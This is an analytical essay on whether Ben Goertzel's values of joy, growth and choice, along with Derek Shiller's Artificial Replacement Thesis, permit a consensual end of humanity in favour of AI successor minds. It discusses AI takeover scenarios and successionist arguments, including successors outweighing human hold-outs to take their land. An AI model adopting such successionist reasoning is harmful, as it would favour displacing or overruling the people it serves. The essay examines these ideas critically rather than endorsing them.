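# Consensual human extinction in favour of more joyful and growing successor minds

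## What are joy, growth and choice, and why was choice added?

Suppose everyone alive agrees to be replaced by artificial minds that are happier than humans and develop faster. Some people have their minds copied into computers, some decide to have no children, some sign over their land and savings, and nobody forces anyone.

Consensual extinction means the end of humanity through steps to which every person affected at the time agrees. It is a useful test for ethics because it removes much of what people ordinarily object to in human extinction, above all the killing and the terror. It is an especially hard test for a proposal by Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has helped build the field of artificial general intelligence (AGI) since the 2000s. AGI is the attempt to make machines with the breadth of a human mind. Goertzel proposed three values, joy, growth and choice, to guide a universe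 in which humans are no longer the most intelligent beings. Choice is meant to protect people from better minds that have other uses for their resources. It is much less clear what the three values imply when people choose extinction, and the answer depends first on what the three words mean.

### A code for minds beyond the human

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, expected technology to fundamentally change the nature of life and mind. He called this change the Transcension, a word he took from the novelist Damien Broderick. He thought the era of human dominance would almost certainly end, unless war first returned people to Stone Age conditions. He asked what would make the result of the Transcension good.

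Goertzel thought ordinary moral rules were the wrong tool. "Be nice to humans" makes sense within a particular ethical system, which belongs to a particular culture, and an AI that repeatedly rewrote its own program would probably drop such a rule at some point. He had the same doubt about "humaneness", an ideal that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, was then putting forward. It included compassion, a sense of humour, curiosity and the wish to be a better person, and Goertzel thought it was too complicated to last. But a principle general enough for any mind might have no content, which would make it useless too, so he looked for something in between.

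Goertzel had a hunch that abstract principles outlast specific ones, and he hoped to test it with experiments on simple self-modifying programs. Even if he was right, a short principle can last while its meaning changes. He expected joy, growth and choice to start out from human concepts and feelings and later acquire "other, related groundings". People who rely on the word "choice" for protection therefore need it to keep covering what they meant by it.

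Goertzel did not claim to have proved that his three values were right. He wrote that ethical reasoning has to end at premises that nobody chooses by reason alone, and he admitted that his own premises suited modern America, with its taste for individual choice, progress and pleasure. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), which made the three values part of a practical philosophy, he repeated that a person or group can only adopt such an outlook, not prove it, and added that it may one day look silly to more advanced minds.

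### From happiness to choice

Goertzel's 2004 essay builds the principle up in stages, each fixing a fault in the one before. It starts with Cosmic Hedonism, which is the principle of maximising the total happiness in the cosmos. He leaves happiness undefined and makes finding out what it is part of the task. But he sees a problem that a definition would not fix. The happiest possible universe might be a single wave of bliss in which thought, life and humanity no longer exist, and the principle gives no reason to reject that outcome because only the total matters.

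Goertzel therefore adds growth, which he defines as "increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe". A pattern can be almost anything with structure, such as a species, a theorem or a piece of music. Unchanging ecstasy no longer satisfies the principle because it creates no new patterns. The two-part principle is Joyous Growth. Since it is usually impossible to maximise two things at once, Goertzel says that in practice the principle means maximising some weighted average of joy and growth.

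Joyous Growth rules out a monotonous universe, but it does not protect people. Human beings are far from maximally happy, and the matter and energy that sustain them could presumably support something happier and more inventive. Goertzel himself concludes that humans are "basically begging to be transcended" and that a universe run on this principle would probably not keep them. He also notes that the principle is consistent with painlessly destroying unhappy or unproductive minds and replacing them with better ones. This is an old problem for any ethics that judges outcomes by their total good, because it values a person only as a place where something good occurs, and so allows a better place to be substituted. Adding growth makes the problem slightly worse, since a mind can now be replaced for being dull as well as for being miserable.

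Under Voluntary Joyous Growth, an agent should maximise happiness, growth and choice. Choice means that sentient beings decide their own destiny, even if they choose unhappiness or stagnation. Choice was added so that someone who wants to replace a discontented mind with a better one has a reason to leave it alone.

How strong a reason? Goertzel gives no formula, but he does speak of weighting the three factors, and it helps to write the weights down. Let *H*, *G* and *C* stand for the totals of happiness, growth and choice. The agent then maximises

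*aH* + *bG* + *cC*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that Goertzel leaves open. Joyous Growth is the case in which *c* is zero, so that replacing a mind is right whenever the weighted gain in happiness and growth is positive. Once *c* is above zero, the gain must also exceed the weighted loss of choice. For any finite *c*, however large, some gain will. Goertzel accepts this. Free choice for all beings, he writes, "is not an absolute commandment", and where two wills conflict he sides with the one whose choice yields more happiness and growth. His own word for what choice supplies against the destruction of inferior minds is "disincentive".

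The sum has another weakness, which he does not discuss. *C* is also a total, so it would include the choices of successor minds, who would perhaps choose more often and among more options than people do. A world that replaced unwilling humans with a larger number of willing successors could therefore score higher on choice as well, so adding *C* to the sum does not solve the problem of replacement.

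Goertzel writes that even if superhuman AIs found a better use for the mass-energy devoted to humans, individual human choices would still be "respected and figured into the equation". Respecting a refusal means treating it as a veto, but the formula only figures it into an equation, where something else can outweigh it.

Goertzel did consider giving choice priority. Under this variant, Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism, minds get what they choose wherever possible, and joy and growth matter only for settling conflicts. He objected that if every mind in the universe retired to a private simulated world to play video games, no wills would conflict, so the principle would let them refuse joy and growth forever. He preferred the flexibility of a three-way balance between joy, growth and choice, but near the end of the essay he admitted strong inclinations towards both the choice-first version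 and pure Joyous Growth, which leaves choice out entirely.

### The later definitions

The definitions had shifted by the time of the Manifesto, whose chapter *Joy, Growth and Choice* describes joy as the feeling of increasing unity, togetherness and order, and growth as the creation of new patterns out of old ones. It attributes choice to individual minds that decide with an intentionality of their own, whether or not they have free will in any grand sense.

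The change to growth matters most for human survival. Under the 2004 definition, replacing a civilisation with something unrelated counts as growth as long as the replacement is richer. The later definition requires continuity, with old patterns expanded and improved into new ones that go beyond them. This is somewhat more protective, but Goertzel adds that some old patterns may have to give way, and he does not say how much of the old must survive in the new.

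The definition of joy has changed more subtly. A feeling of *increasing* unity cannot go on forever in a universe that has finished unifying, so the static bliss that was a problem for Cosmic Hedonism would no longer count as lasting joy. But valuing increasing unity also favours merging, and the boundaries between persons are among the obstacles to that. Goertzel writes that there could be joy and growth in a cosmos without individuals, whereas choice requires them. In the later scheme, then, only choice gives a reason to keep separate persons in the universe. Choice requires only individuals of some kind, which successor minds could be.

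The 2004 essay also contains a rival account of happiness. Rafal Smigrodzki, a fellow member of a futurist mailing list, had proposed that ethics should seek rules that will be accepted. Goertzel thought this came close to his own principle, and to show why, he described happiness as the state of a mind that can determine enough of its destiny by free choice. If happiness is that, joy and choice are nearly the same, and an arrangement to which everyone agrees promotes both. But he recognised that minds often accept rules that are bad for them by their own standards, out of ignorance, stupidity or self-delusion, so he added that the community accepting the rules should be growing in knowledge, intelligence and self-awareness.

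### Attractors

Goertzel explains why he picked these three values with an idea from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which studies how systems change over time. An attractor is a pattern in which a system tends to end up from many different starting points, as a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom. The starting points that lead to an attractor are called its basin. Goertzel suggests that some values are "universal attractors", which tend to arise in many complex systems, including human minds, under many circumstances. He thinks this is part of why people find them convincing.

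His evidence is his interpretation of natural history. The universe keeps producing new patterns, which lead to more patterns. If humans are capable of deeper joy than trilobites or pigs, evolution has moved towards joy. Strong-willed creatures also emerge from weaker-willed ones and survive because of their wills.

The case for growth is the strongest of these, at least for the stretch of cosmic history that has produced life. The case for choice is much weaker than it looks. Evolution has produced creatures with powerful wills, but a lion has a will and shows no regard for the antelope's. Voluntary Joyous Growth protects people because other minds value their choices, and the survival of strong-willed creatures is no evidence that valuing others' choices tends to arise.

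Even if the whole claim is true, the fact that a value tends to arise does not show that it is right. Goertzel says as much when he introduces the idea, writing that universal attractors are not logically correct, though "in a sense, they follow from the universe". A few pages later he proposes that, other things equal, ethical principles are better the more they harmonise with the attractors that guide the universe. This is a value judgement, and it needs a defence beyond a description of the universe. His own examples count against it. He allows that a power-hungry AI may be an attractor, hard to stop once it gets going, and his only reassurance is a guess that few starting points lead there. He also calls belief in God a near-consensus of humanity, yet considers it his duty to keep it out of AGIs. He could answer that religion reflects a quirk of human brains and so is not a *universal*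 attractor, but patterns that don't depend on such quirks can be just as unwelcome, such as parasites, which turn up wherever there are hosts.

A more modest version of the argument survives. Someone who already has reason to care about joy, growth and choice is wise to ask which values have a chance of lasting, and can reasonably put effort into those. Persistence then helps them choose among values they endorse on other grounds.

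### Does compassion follow?

Goertzel considered making compassion a fourth value but decided it was unnecessary because it follows from the other three. He argues that compassion is inevitable among beings who respect one another's choices and want to spread joy and growth through the universe, since being good to others is generally an effective way to get them to contribute. He sees the same logic in early human tribes, where kindness kept useful companions alive whether or not they were relatives.

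The argument assumes much of what it concludes, since beings who respect everyone's choices and wish everyone joy are already close to compassionate. It adds an incentive for compassion, but that incentive holds only while the others have something to offer. Tribe members needed each other, but it is hard to see what a vastly superior mind would need from human beings. Goertzel grants that large societies such as modern America give people no such direct reason for kindness, and he claims only that a *modest* level of compassion is an attractor.

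He later gave compassion a different basis. The Manifesto chapter defines it as valuing joy, growth and choice beyond the boundaries of one's own mind, body or self. Goertzel (2010), in *Some Cosmist Principles*, calls it a critical principle of the universe, an aspect of the tendency of patterns to continue once they exist. Defining compassion removes the need to derive it, but provides no argument that powerful minds will have it.

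Goertzel writes that once choice has value, the urge to dissolve "bad" minds gives way to a compassionate urge to help them grow and be joyful. Minds with that urge would not necessarily leave people as they are, and might well talk to them, patiently and with good arguments, about becoming something else.

### Can a goal be stupid?

If some goals were foolish in themselves, sufficiently clever minds might see this and give them up, which would lend considerable support to the attractor claim. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) argued over this point in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. At the time, Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a research group worried about AI.

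Goertzel had long defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", whatever the content of those goals. By this definition, a system that reshaped every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be intelligent. Goertzel still called that goal stupid and somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that he did not know what this meant, and that the goal was stupid by Goertzel's standards only in the sense that Goertzel had other goals. He added that a machine with this goal would be unlikely to change it, because it would then make fewer Mickey Mouse shapes, which would be a loss by its current standard.

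When pressed to define a stupid goal, Goertzel offered what he called a first rough stab. He called a goal stupid if a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to arrive at it after interacting flexibly with the universe and revising its top-level goals in the light of experience. He also doubted that any real mind could run on explicit goals alone. Pursuing them takes a lot of computation, so he thought much of what a mind does must come from implicit processes entangled with its surroundings, and these could lead it away from an obsession.

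That last suggestion is serious, and it directly addresses Muehlhauser's argument, since a system that does not consistently act on its goals will not consistently guard them either. But the definition is only a forecast of where minds end up. It has the same gap as the attractor argument, because if minds of this kind reliably came to regard slow, unhappy creatures as a waste of matter, then keeping such creatures alive would be the stupid goal by this definition.

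*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. Goertzel allowed that this might be true but asked who cares about "in principle". He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" instead, which holds that intelligence and goals are highly correlated in practice. He thought a superintelligence set to calculate the decimals of pi would very likely end up doing something less idiotic. Even a strong correlation would leave open which goals go with great intelligence, and respect for the choices of lesser minds is not obviously one of them. By the end, Goertzel accused Muehlhauser's side of letting strong intuitions drive weak arguments, then admitted that in his own hopes too "reason is far weaker than intuition".

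### What Goertzel says now

In October 2025 Goertzel published *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Clark's *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* (2025), Goertzel grants in the essay that nobody can be certain that AGI will not lead to human extinction, but calls the step from uncertainty to "everybody dies" a failure of imagination.

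He was more specific in a 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He said that if builders design the first AGI to care about humans and other sentient beings, it will probably keep caring as it improves itself. He claims to have a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument for this, based on fixed-point theorems. A fixed point is a state that a process leaves unchanged, in this case a compassionate set of values that survives self-modification. He has no such argument for an AGI that starts out selfish or cruel. He told Shapira that such an AGI might also converge on compassion, but that he had tried and failed to convince himself of this.

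This argument is much weaker than one for a universal attractor. The 2004 essay described patterns that arise from a wide variety of starting points, while the argument he now trusts covers only minds that start in the right place. He still calls the orthogonality thesis dishonest and misleading, but he agreed with Shapira that some possible AI probably combines extreme intelligence with repellent values. He doesn't think this matters much, because nobody is picking minds at random. He compares it to parenthood, saying that a random child might not love him, but he raised his own children in a particular way. He worries that the people who build the first AGI may be focused on wealth and power.

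Goertzel wants compassion to persist in a superintelligence whose other values may change in ways nobody can foresee, a tension that bears directly on human survival. He told Shapira that every complex self-organising system has two drives, one to maintain its boundaries and one to grow beyond what it was, and that nobody will succeed in confining a superintelligence to a fixed course. He would not want to confine it either, because he thinks fixing the values of one part of society in 2026 would invite bizarre failures. Compassion could persist through such change if it is abstract enough, as he argued in 2004 that lasting values must be. But the more abstract it is, the less clear it is what a compassionate superintelligence would want for human beings, and whether that would include their staying human.

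## Does a consensual end of humanity satisfy all three values?

A compassionate superintelligence that wanted people to become something else might never need to force them, because it could make an offer and they could accept. They could accept in at least three ways, which differ in who dies and in what remains of humanity afterwards. The rates and scores used here to compare them are illustrations, not forecasts.

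### Three routes

One route is uploading, in which a computer takes a copy of a person's mind and the person gives up the biological body. If births balanced ordinary deaths and 2% of the remaining biological humans uploaded each year, their number would halve in about 35 years and fall to about 13% of the original after a century. Fewer people would upload each year as the population shrank, so starting from 8 billion, it would take more than 1,100 years for the expected number to fall below one.

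If an upload is the same person as the one who agreed to it, the biological species ends without anyone having to die. Otherwise, each person who uploads dies and is replaced by a close copy.

People could also stop having children, or have very few. Suppose each woman has roughly 0.7 children, a third of the 2.1 or so that would keep the population level, so that each generation is a third the size of the last. If today's 8 billion people count as one generation, about 135,000 people are left after ten more, and humanity ends after about 21, or roughly 630 years at thirty years per generation. If nobody has children, it ends in about 120 years, the length of the longest human lives. In both cases everyone eventually dies and the species ends, but nobody dies sooner than they otherwise would. The last generation would have no younger people to grow its food or nurse it, so it would depend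 on successor minds for both.

The third route is ceding resources, which requires nobody to die. Suppose people give up 5% of what they still hold each year. Their share of all wealth falls to about half after 14 years and under 1% after 90. They might not feel poorer, though. If all wealth, human and successor, grows by 6% a year before each transfer, human wealth still grows by 0.7% a year (1.06 × 0.95 = 1.007), so after 90 years people own nearly twice as much as they started with. The species survives without power, and it lives well for as long as the successors allow it.

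Ceding resources is therefore not extinction in itself, but it takes away people's ability to change course, and the resources can include more than money. Goertzel says individuals could choose to let their own "mass-energy be deployed in some other way", and a person's mass-energy includes their body. People could also easily combine the routes. A couple might have no children, leave their house to a successor mind and upload at eighty.

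### Scoring three worlds

We can compare three possible worlds at the same distant date by scoring each out of ten for joy, growth and choice. In the first, humanity continues much as it is. In the second, successor minds have replaced humanity, and everyone agreed to it. In the third, the same successors have replaced humanity by force.

| World | Joy | Growth | Choice | Total, equal weights | Total, choice counted double |
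|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 5 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| Consensual succession | 9 | 9 | 8 | 26 | 34 |
| Forced succession | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 22 |

Forced succession gets 2 for choice rather than 0 because the successors make choices of their own.

The debate about AI mostly concerns extinction that nobody agreed to. For example, Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, examines whether it would be bad if a superintelligence with misaligned values caused it. A principle that includes choice can still favour forced succession, which beats continuation by 20 to 17 when the three values have equal weights. If choice weighs *c* times as much as each of the other two values, continuation scores 9 + 8*c* and forced succession 18 + 2*c*, so continuation wins only if *c* is greater than 1.5. Goertzel leaves the weights open, so his principle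 doesn't settle which of the two is better.

No weight on choice makes continuation score higher than consensual succession. Consensual succession scores 18 + 8*c* and continuation scores 9 + 8*c*, where *c* is the weight on choice, so succession leads by 9 points whatever *c* is. If joy and growth counted for nothing, the two worlds would tie. This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because weighting choice more heavily can't change the ranking of two worlds that contain equal amounts of it. A world in which everyone agreed to human extinction seems to contain as much choice as one in which everyone agreed to continue.

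Someone who thinks continuation is better could challenge consensual succession's 8 for choice, perhaps because the agreement was hasty or the persuasion too skilful. But if the three values have equal weight, succession still leads by 18 to 17 even with a zero for choice. If choice counts double, continuation wins only when succession's score for choice falls below 3.5.

Perhaps choice shouldn't be treated as a quantity at all. Many people think of consent as a constraint, a veto that no gain can override. Under the individual-choice principle, nobody may dispose of a person's life, body or resources without that person's agreement, and the agreement is enough. This rules out forced succession whatever the totals are. It doesn't rule out consensual succession, because nobody uses the veto, and the principle gives nobody a reason to use it. Both remaining worlds satisfy the principle, so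 only joy and growth are left to compare them by, and succession wins by 18 to 9.

The comparison leaves out a mixed world, which is closer to what Goertzel expects. Chace, in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, reports him as saying that some people will probably stay broadly human, without most of the pain, while others fuse with a superhuman mind as aggressively as they can. Goertzel sees nothing wrong with either choice. People could switch between these lives at will, or run copies of themselves to try several at once.

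A mixed world could score almost as high as complete succession. Suppose humans keep 1% of all resources and get joy and growth from it at the human rate, while successors use the other 99%. Joy comes to 8.96 and growth to 8.95, so with the same 8 for choice the total is 25.91, against 26 for complete succession. If having human life available as an option adds even a tenth of a point to choice, the mixed world scores higher. This is a good argument for keeping the option open, but in the consensual case nobody chooses it. The reserved 1% goes unused, and after a while there is a small but definite reason to use it for something else.

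### Does growth have to continue from humans?

The continuity that *Joy, Growth and Choice* requires of growth looks more promising as a defence. If the achievements of minds unconnected to humanity don't count, the 9 for growth is too high. But consensual succession leads by 9 points with equal weights, so even a growth score of zero would only produce a tie. Continuity would exclude succession only if it were a requirement for every acceptable future, and Goertzel doesn't present it that way.

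Most consensual successions would probably meet the condition anyway. Uploads start as copies of human minds. In his 2025 essay, Goertzel describes future AGIs as "mind children" that begin with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. A childless humanity could leave its libraries to such minds. The condition is most doubtful when people cede their resources to minds that have no human origin and no interest in human things.

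Goertzel apparently thinks that not very much of humanity must carry over for it to continue. In *What Is Cosmism?*, he considers a "continuous evolute" of himself that might exist in some more advanced era, and says it is unclear whether it would still identify as the same self. So a thing can continue, in his sense, without remaining what it was. Near the end of the 2004 essay, he lists human things for which he has immense affection, including mathematics, music, families, rock bands and research teams, but says that what matters most is the joy, growth and freedom they express. He cares much more about the universe inheriting those than about whether the human race lasts for millions of years. On this view, continuity depends on preserving the most abstract features of human life, which are also the easiest for a successor to share.

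An objector could, with some reason, require that a minimum share of the original patterns survive. If each generation of minds keeps 90% of the patterns it inherits, every generation is recognisably continuous with the one before, yet less than a tenth of the original patterns remain after 22 generations. A rule that only compared each generation with the previous one would allow this loss. But a humanity that continued would lose patterns too, as languages, crafts and religions died out. A few thousand years of ordinary history might also fail to meet a minimum high enough to exclude succession.

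The two drives that Goertzel described to Shapira are an account of how living systems behave, and he means them to apply to humanity as well. One could argue that a humanity that ends itself has abandoned the drive to maintain its boundaries and is no longer growing in the full sense. This argument has some appeal, but a description of how living systems behave doesn't give humanity a duty to keep its boundaries. The successors would also have boundaries of their own to maintain.

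The objector probably holds a separate value, the preservation of what already exists. Philip Sutton, who reviewed an earlier version of the 2004 essay, told Goertzel that he had left this value out. Goertzel named it Nostalgia and replied that it was not very important to him. He thought people should be free to keep the things they love, but he saw no intrinsic value in maintaining the past. He also expected little conflict between Nostalgia and growth, because the universe is large and nobody cares about much of it. The two would conflict only in a "full" universe, where every piece of mass-energy is part of a pattern that somebody cherishes, and in that case he would choose growth.

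That answer protects something only if someone wants to preserve it. This works well enough for a forest or a piece of music that somebody cares about. But if everyone who cares about human life has agreed to give it up, no one is left whose wish could protect it.

### Which choosers count?

Choice could mean that beings make the decisions they now face, which consensual extinction satisfies by definition. But it could also mean that the universe should continue to contain beings who make decisions, in which case a decision that leaves nobody to make any more seems odd.

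Goertzel comes close to this second meaning when he works out the consequences of Smigrodzki's proposal that ethics should find rules that will be accepted. Rules need someone to accept them, so he concludes that there must continue to be a community that can accept them, which he words as "Create or maintain a community of volitional minds". Because of the "or", people who end the human community and create an artificial one have complied with this rule.

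Successors who choose would therefore provide the lasting supply of choosers, and could easily provide more than required. If a thousand successors could live on the resources one person uses, their world would contain many more choices than a human one, and the choice score for consensual succession would rise above 8. Requiring a lasting supply of choosers would then weaken the case for continuation.

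Valuing lasting choice does rule out some successions. Goertzel told Shapira that he expects decentralised superintelligences to form what he calls a mindplex, which is more unified than a human society but less unified than a single human mind, and whose members can swap brain matter as much as they wish. If minds merged for the sake of joy so completely that no part decided anything separately, only one chooser would remain. Someone who values lasting choice therefore has a reason to reject succession by a single mind, however blissful, but so far none to reject succession by many minds. To reject both, they must require the choosers to be human, a condition found in neither of Goertzel's definitions.

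### The "Tao of Speciecide"

Goertzel himself considered voluntary extinction in 2004. He starts from Nietzsche's view that people usually die badly because they don't know when or how to die, and that a mature and powerful mind would choose its time and make its death as beautiful as its life. Goertzel imagines a whole species doing this, which he calls the "Tao of Speciecide". The species recognises that it has "brilliantly and dangerously obsoleted itself" and reached a natural end, and it ends its existence gracefully.

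He then concludes that a consensual end of humanity would not conflict with compassion. Voluntary Joyous Growth doesn't favour extinguishing beings without their permission. But he writes that if a species wants to annihilate itself because it feels that something better could use its mass-energy, "it's perfectly Compassionate to allow it to do so".

In the next paragraph Goertzel says that he is being "intentionally outrageous". In his heart he doesn't want the human race to end itself for the sake of beauty, to make room for more intelligent beings or for any other reason, and he would never act against his own species. He wrote the passage to counterbalance what he saw as too much emphasis on preserving humans. In practice he recommends mixing Voluntary Joyous Growth with what he calls Cautious Developmentalism, which means keeping human life basically as it is while researching more radical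 change very slowly.

It would be unfair to read the passage as advocacy, because Goertzel says he hopes humanity will survive. But he calls this hope a strong personal bias and says he doesn't know whether humanity's survival is "best" in a general sense. His position still permits a consensual extinction, and it is hard to see how he could rule it out using joy, growth and choice alone. By his own account of Nostalgia, an attachment like this one counts because a sentient being has it and may act on it, so it gives nobody else a reason to stay.

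The test for permitting extinction also changes halfway through, from whether *beings* have given permission to what *a species* wants. A species has no wants apart from those of its members, who may disagree. Goertzel's disclaimer suggests that he would be among those who disagreed.

### Ten hold-outs

Suppose nearly everyone has gone, but ten people refuse to go. They live in a valley that the successors would like to turn into computing machinery.

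Under Goertzel's rule for conflicting wills, the side whose choice yields more happiness and growth prevails. On the scores used above, a given share of resources yields 9 points of joy and growth in human hands and 18 in the successors', so the hold-outs lose the valley.

The ratio would be the same if all 8 billion people on Earth refused, rather than just ten. Goertzel's rule drops choice from the comparison when two choices conflict, so a unanimous human refusal would count for no more than the refusal of ten. It also doesn't matter that one valley is a tiny part of the universe, because the rule depends only on which side's choice produces more, not on whether the extra is worth driving people from their homes.

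This may be harsher than Goertzel intended, since he also wanted human choices to count in the sum. So suppose the agent counts the hold-outs' frustrated choice as a loss. On the scores in the table, they keep the valley if choice weighs more than 1.5 times as much as each of the other values, which is the same threshold as for humanity as a whole. But each of ten people left on an empty planet may well occupy more land than each of the 8 billion did. If they have ten times as much land each, the successors gain ten times as much by taking it, while the number of refusals stays the same. Choice then has to weigh more than 15 times as much as each of the other values to protect them. The last people to refuse would therefore be the least protected, unless they were willing to live on much less land.

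Goertzel recommends a version of the Transcension that makes every possible effort to let all humans go on living on Earth as they do now, if they wish, but he doubts anyone could promise this. That leaves three options: lying about it, convincing people that the risk is worth taking, or going ahead against most people's will. He chooses persuasion because it respects free choice, and he hopes that a majority will agree, after which "democracy is satisfied and growth is satisfied". Under the more cautious plan, an AI steward would allow a move towards the Transcension only with the agreement of "the vast majority of human beings". Neither plan requires unanimity, so ten objectors out of 8 billion people could not block either.

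The hold-outs do better under Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism, which puts choice first and considers joy and growth only when people's choices conflict. If the successors would be just as happy with an uninhabited valley, they must use that one, even if it yields slightly less. This variant lets people refuse joy and growth forever, which Goertzel counted against it but which the hold-outs need.

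Even so, putting choice first doesn't give the hold-outs a veto. If the successors want the hold-outs' valley and will accept no other, the two groups' choices conflict, and joy and growth decide the matter. Because the successors have more of both, they could create such a conflict and win it by insisting on what the hold-outs have.

In that case, only choice as a constraint protects the hold-outs, and how well depends on what counts as theirs. Goertzel told Shapira about a libertarian friend, Sasha Chislenko, who believed that every molecule of air should someday carry a barcode and that only people with enough money should be allowed to breathe it. Few people would go that far, but a rule that protects only what each person owns may still leave ten hold-outs with secure title to their houses and no water if their former neighbours have all freely signed over the river, the roads and the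 power supply.

Suppose the ten are treated well, and after some years they change their minds and agree to go. The veto no longer protects anyone, and putting choice first gives no reason to object either, since nobody's wishes conflict. The only principle in Goertzel's essay that would still rule this out is Human Preservationism. It puts the survival of the human race first, so people may not leave it even if they all want to. Goertzel calls this a perfectly consistent philosophy, though he knows of no serious transhumanist thinker who holds it.

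### Three verdicts

One can accept the unanimous case because everyone chose it and the successors flourish. On this view, the sadness people feel about it now is like the affection in Goertzel's disclaimer, which is sincere but doesn't make a free decision wrong. Anyone who holds this view should be prepared to apply it to every route that ends the species, including the one in which nobody uploads and the last human dies in a nursing home run by machines.

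Another response is that the consent must be defective. Goertzel's worry about ignorance and self-delusion applies here, since it is hard to imagine 8 billion people agreeing to anything without a good deal of both. But this is an objection to how people decided, and it would not apply if they had decided with full information and no pressure.

The third verdict is that the list of values is incomplete. Perhaps humanity's continuation has some value that joy, growth and choice don't capture, and that the people alive at one time can't cancel by consenting to extinction. Of the three verdicts, only this one counts against extinction even when the consent is sound. It need not lead to coercion, because one can think a decision is a terrible mistake and still let people make it. But anyone who wants this value to protect humanity, and not only to make its end regrettable, has to be willing to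 overrule everyone alive.

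## What reasons are given for stepping aside willingly?

For everyone alive to agree to end humanity, they would need a reason that persuades even people who are fond of human life and don't judge the world by its total joy and growth. Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for successor minds to take humanity's place, and its defenders have offered several such reasons. The most careful argument comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller and starts from a belief about climate change that many people already hold.

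### Shiller's argument

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that people should bring about the extinction of their own species once they can create artificial beings with much better lives. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis. It rests on four premises:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally.
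2. It will be comparatively easy to make those minds without human vices.
3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Resources are finite, and artificial beings could get more well-being out of them than humans do.

Shiller assumes that artificial minds could have consciousness, emotion, relationships, creativity and whatever freedom of will people have. He admits that consciousness is probably the most controversial of these. In a footnote he argues that if artificial parts can do the work of neurons, the right arrangement of those parts would behave as people do. We credit other animals with experience because they behave like us as a result of similar processes, and he thinks the same evidence should count for machines. People would probably want stronger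 evidence before giving up their place to a machine.

The claim about vices starts from evolution, which favoured traits that kept our ancestors alive, whether or not those traits made them happy. The results include ageing, insatiable desires, cruelty and prejudice. Designers wouldn't have to copy these traits, but might do so by accident. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton notes that today's AI learns from human data, and people put their vices into what they write. Sutton expects later systems to learn from experience instead. They would then no longer learn vices from human data, but they could pick up new ones.

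Shiller thinks the land, energy and effort that keep a person alive could support artificial beings who live better. On this view, each human life takes the place of a better one, so the reason to create better beings is also a reason for humans to step aside. If there were enough resources for both, people could build happy machines and carry on having children.

### From not harming to helping

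Shiller defends his third premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, by appealing to a prohibition that more people accept. Under this prohibition, the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, people should not improve their own lives in ways that do far greater harm to future generations, even if doing so changes who will exist.

Both principles mention who will exist because of what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who is born. Suppose we burn cheap fuel now, and the people alive in two centuries have lives worth 4 out of 10. If we had held back, different people would have had lives worth 8. The people who do exist can't complain that we made them worse off, because their lives are worth living and they would otherwise never have existed. Most people think we would still have acted wrongly, even though we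 made no particular person worse off. Shiller concludes that the wrong consists in choosing a lower level of well-being over a higher one.

That reason applies equally to improvements. If it is wrong to choose a future where people live at level 4 over one where different people live at level 8, it seems wrong to choose human descendants at level 5 over artificial successors at level 9.

Shiller doubts that we can keep the prohibition on spoiling the future without also accepting a duty to improve it. One proposal is that spoiling the future is something we do, while failing to improve it is something we merely allow. He finds this distinction highly suspect. He thinks it gains plausibility from the distinction between intending a harm and foreseeing it, which can't separate his two principles because neither is about intentions. Another proposal is that people may decline to raise well-being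 but may not lower it. This requires a baseline, and the non-identity problem rules out the obvious one, how well the same people would otherwise have fared. Shiller also considers using the course that history is already on, but he doubts that there is such a course when everything depends on what we decide.

He also argues that the good a policy does must count for something. Almost any policy with large effects on the far future will do some harm and some good, and if only the harm counted, nearly all such policies would be wrong.

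A similar argument also applies to individual parents. The ethicist Julian Savulescu holds that parents should select the child, of those they could have, who is likely to have the best life. Shiller extends this to artificial children because he thinks it doesn't matter morally what a child is made of or whose body it came from. He prefers his own principle because it also covers every later generation. If the successors could build a lasting utopia, the benefits would keep accumulating long after the first generation.

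### The limits of the thesis

Shiller recommends "engineering" extinction, but he rules out suicide and the use of force against the wishes of living people. People would have artificial children in place of natural ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last. He says the final generation needn't be lonely, because its members would have one another and their artificial offspring for company. Of the three routes to consensual extinction, he combines childlessness with ceding resources and leaves out uploading.

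He also leaves open how strong the reason is. People who refuse may have done nothing wrong, and a right to reproductive autonomy may give them the final say over what kind of children to have. He claims only that replacement is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

None of these limits follows from the four premises, though, because they contain nothing about consent. In a footnote, Shiller mentions a stronger thesis that he considers about as plausible, that people should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals and free more resources. Animals can't agree to that. If only people may refuse, it is because of a right that Shiller adds to the premises.

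### Objections and replies

Shiller accepts that human life is good partly because of its flaws. Achievement needs obstacles, and someone who could have anything at once might lead a happy but meaningless life. But he thinks it very unlikely that people have happened upon the ideal amount of misery. Nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that solvency will mean more to them later. And if some flaws are valuable, designers could supply them by making beings who die, gamble too much, or look for love and usually fail to find it. A flaw chosen by a designer would be as much an external obstacle for those beings as evolved flaws are for us, so it need not be a sham.

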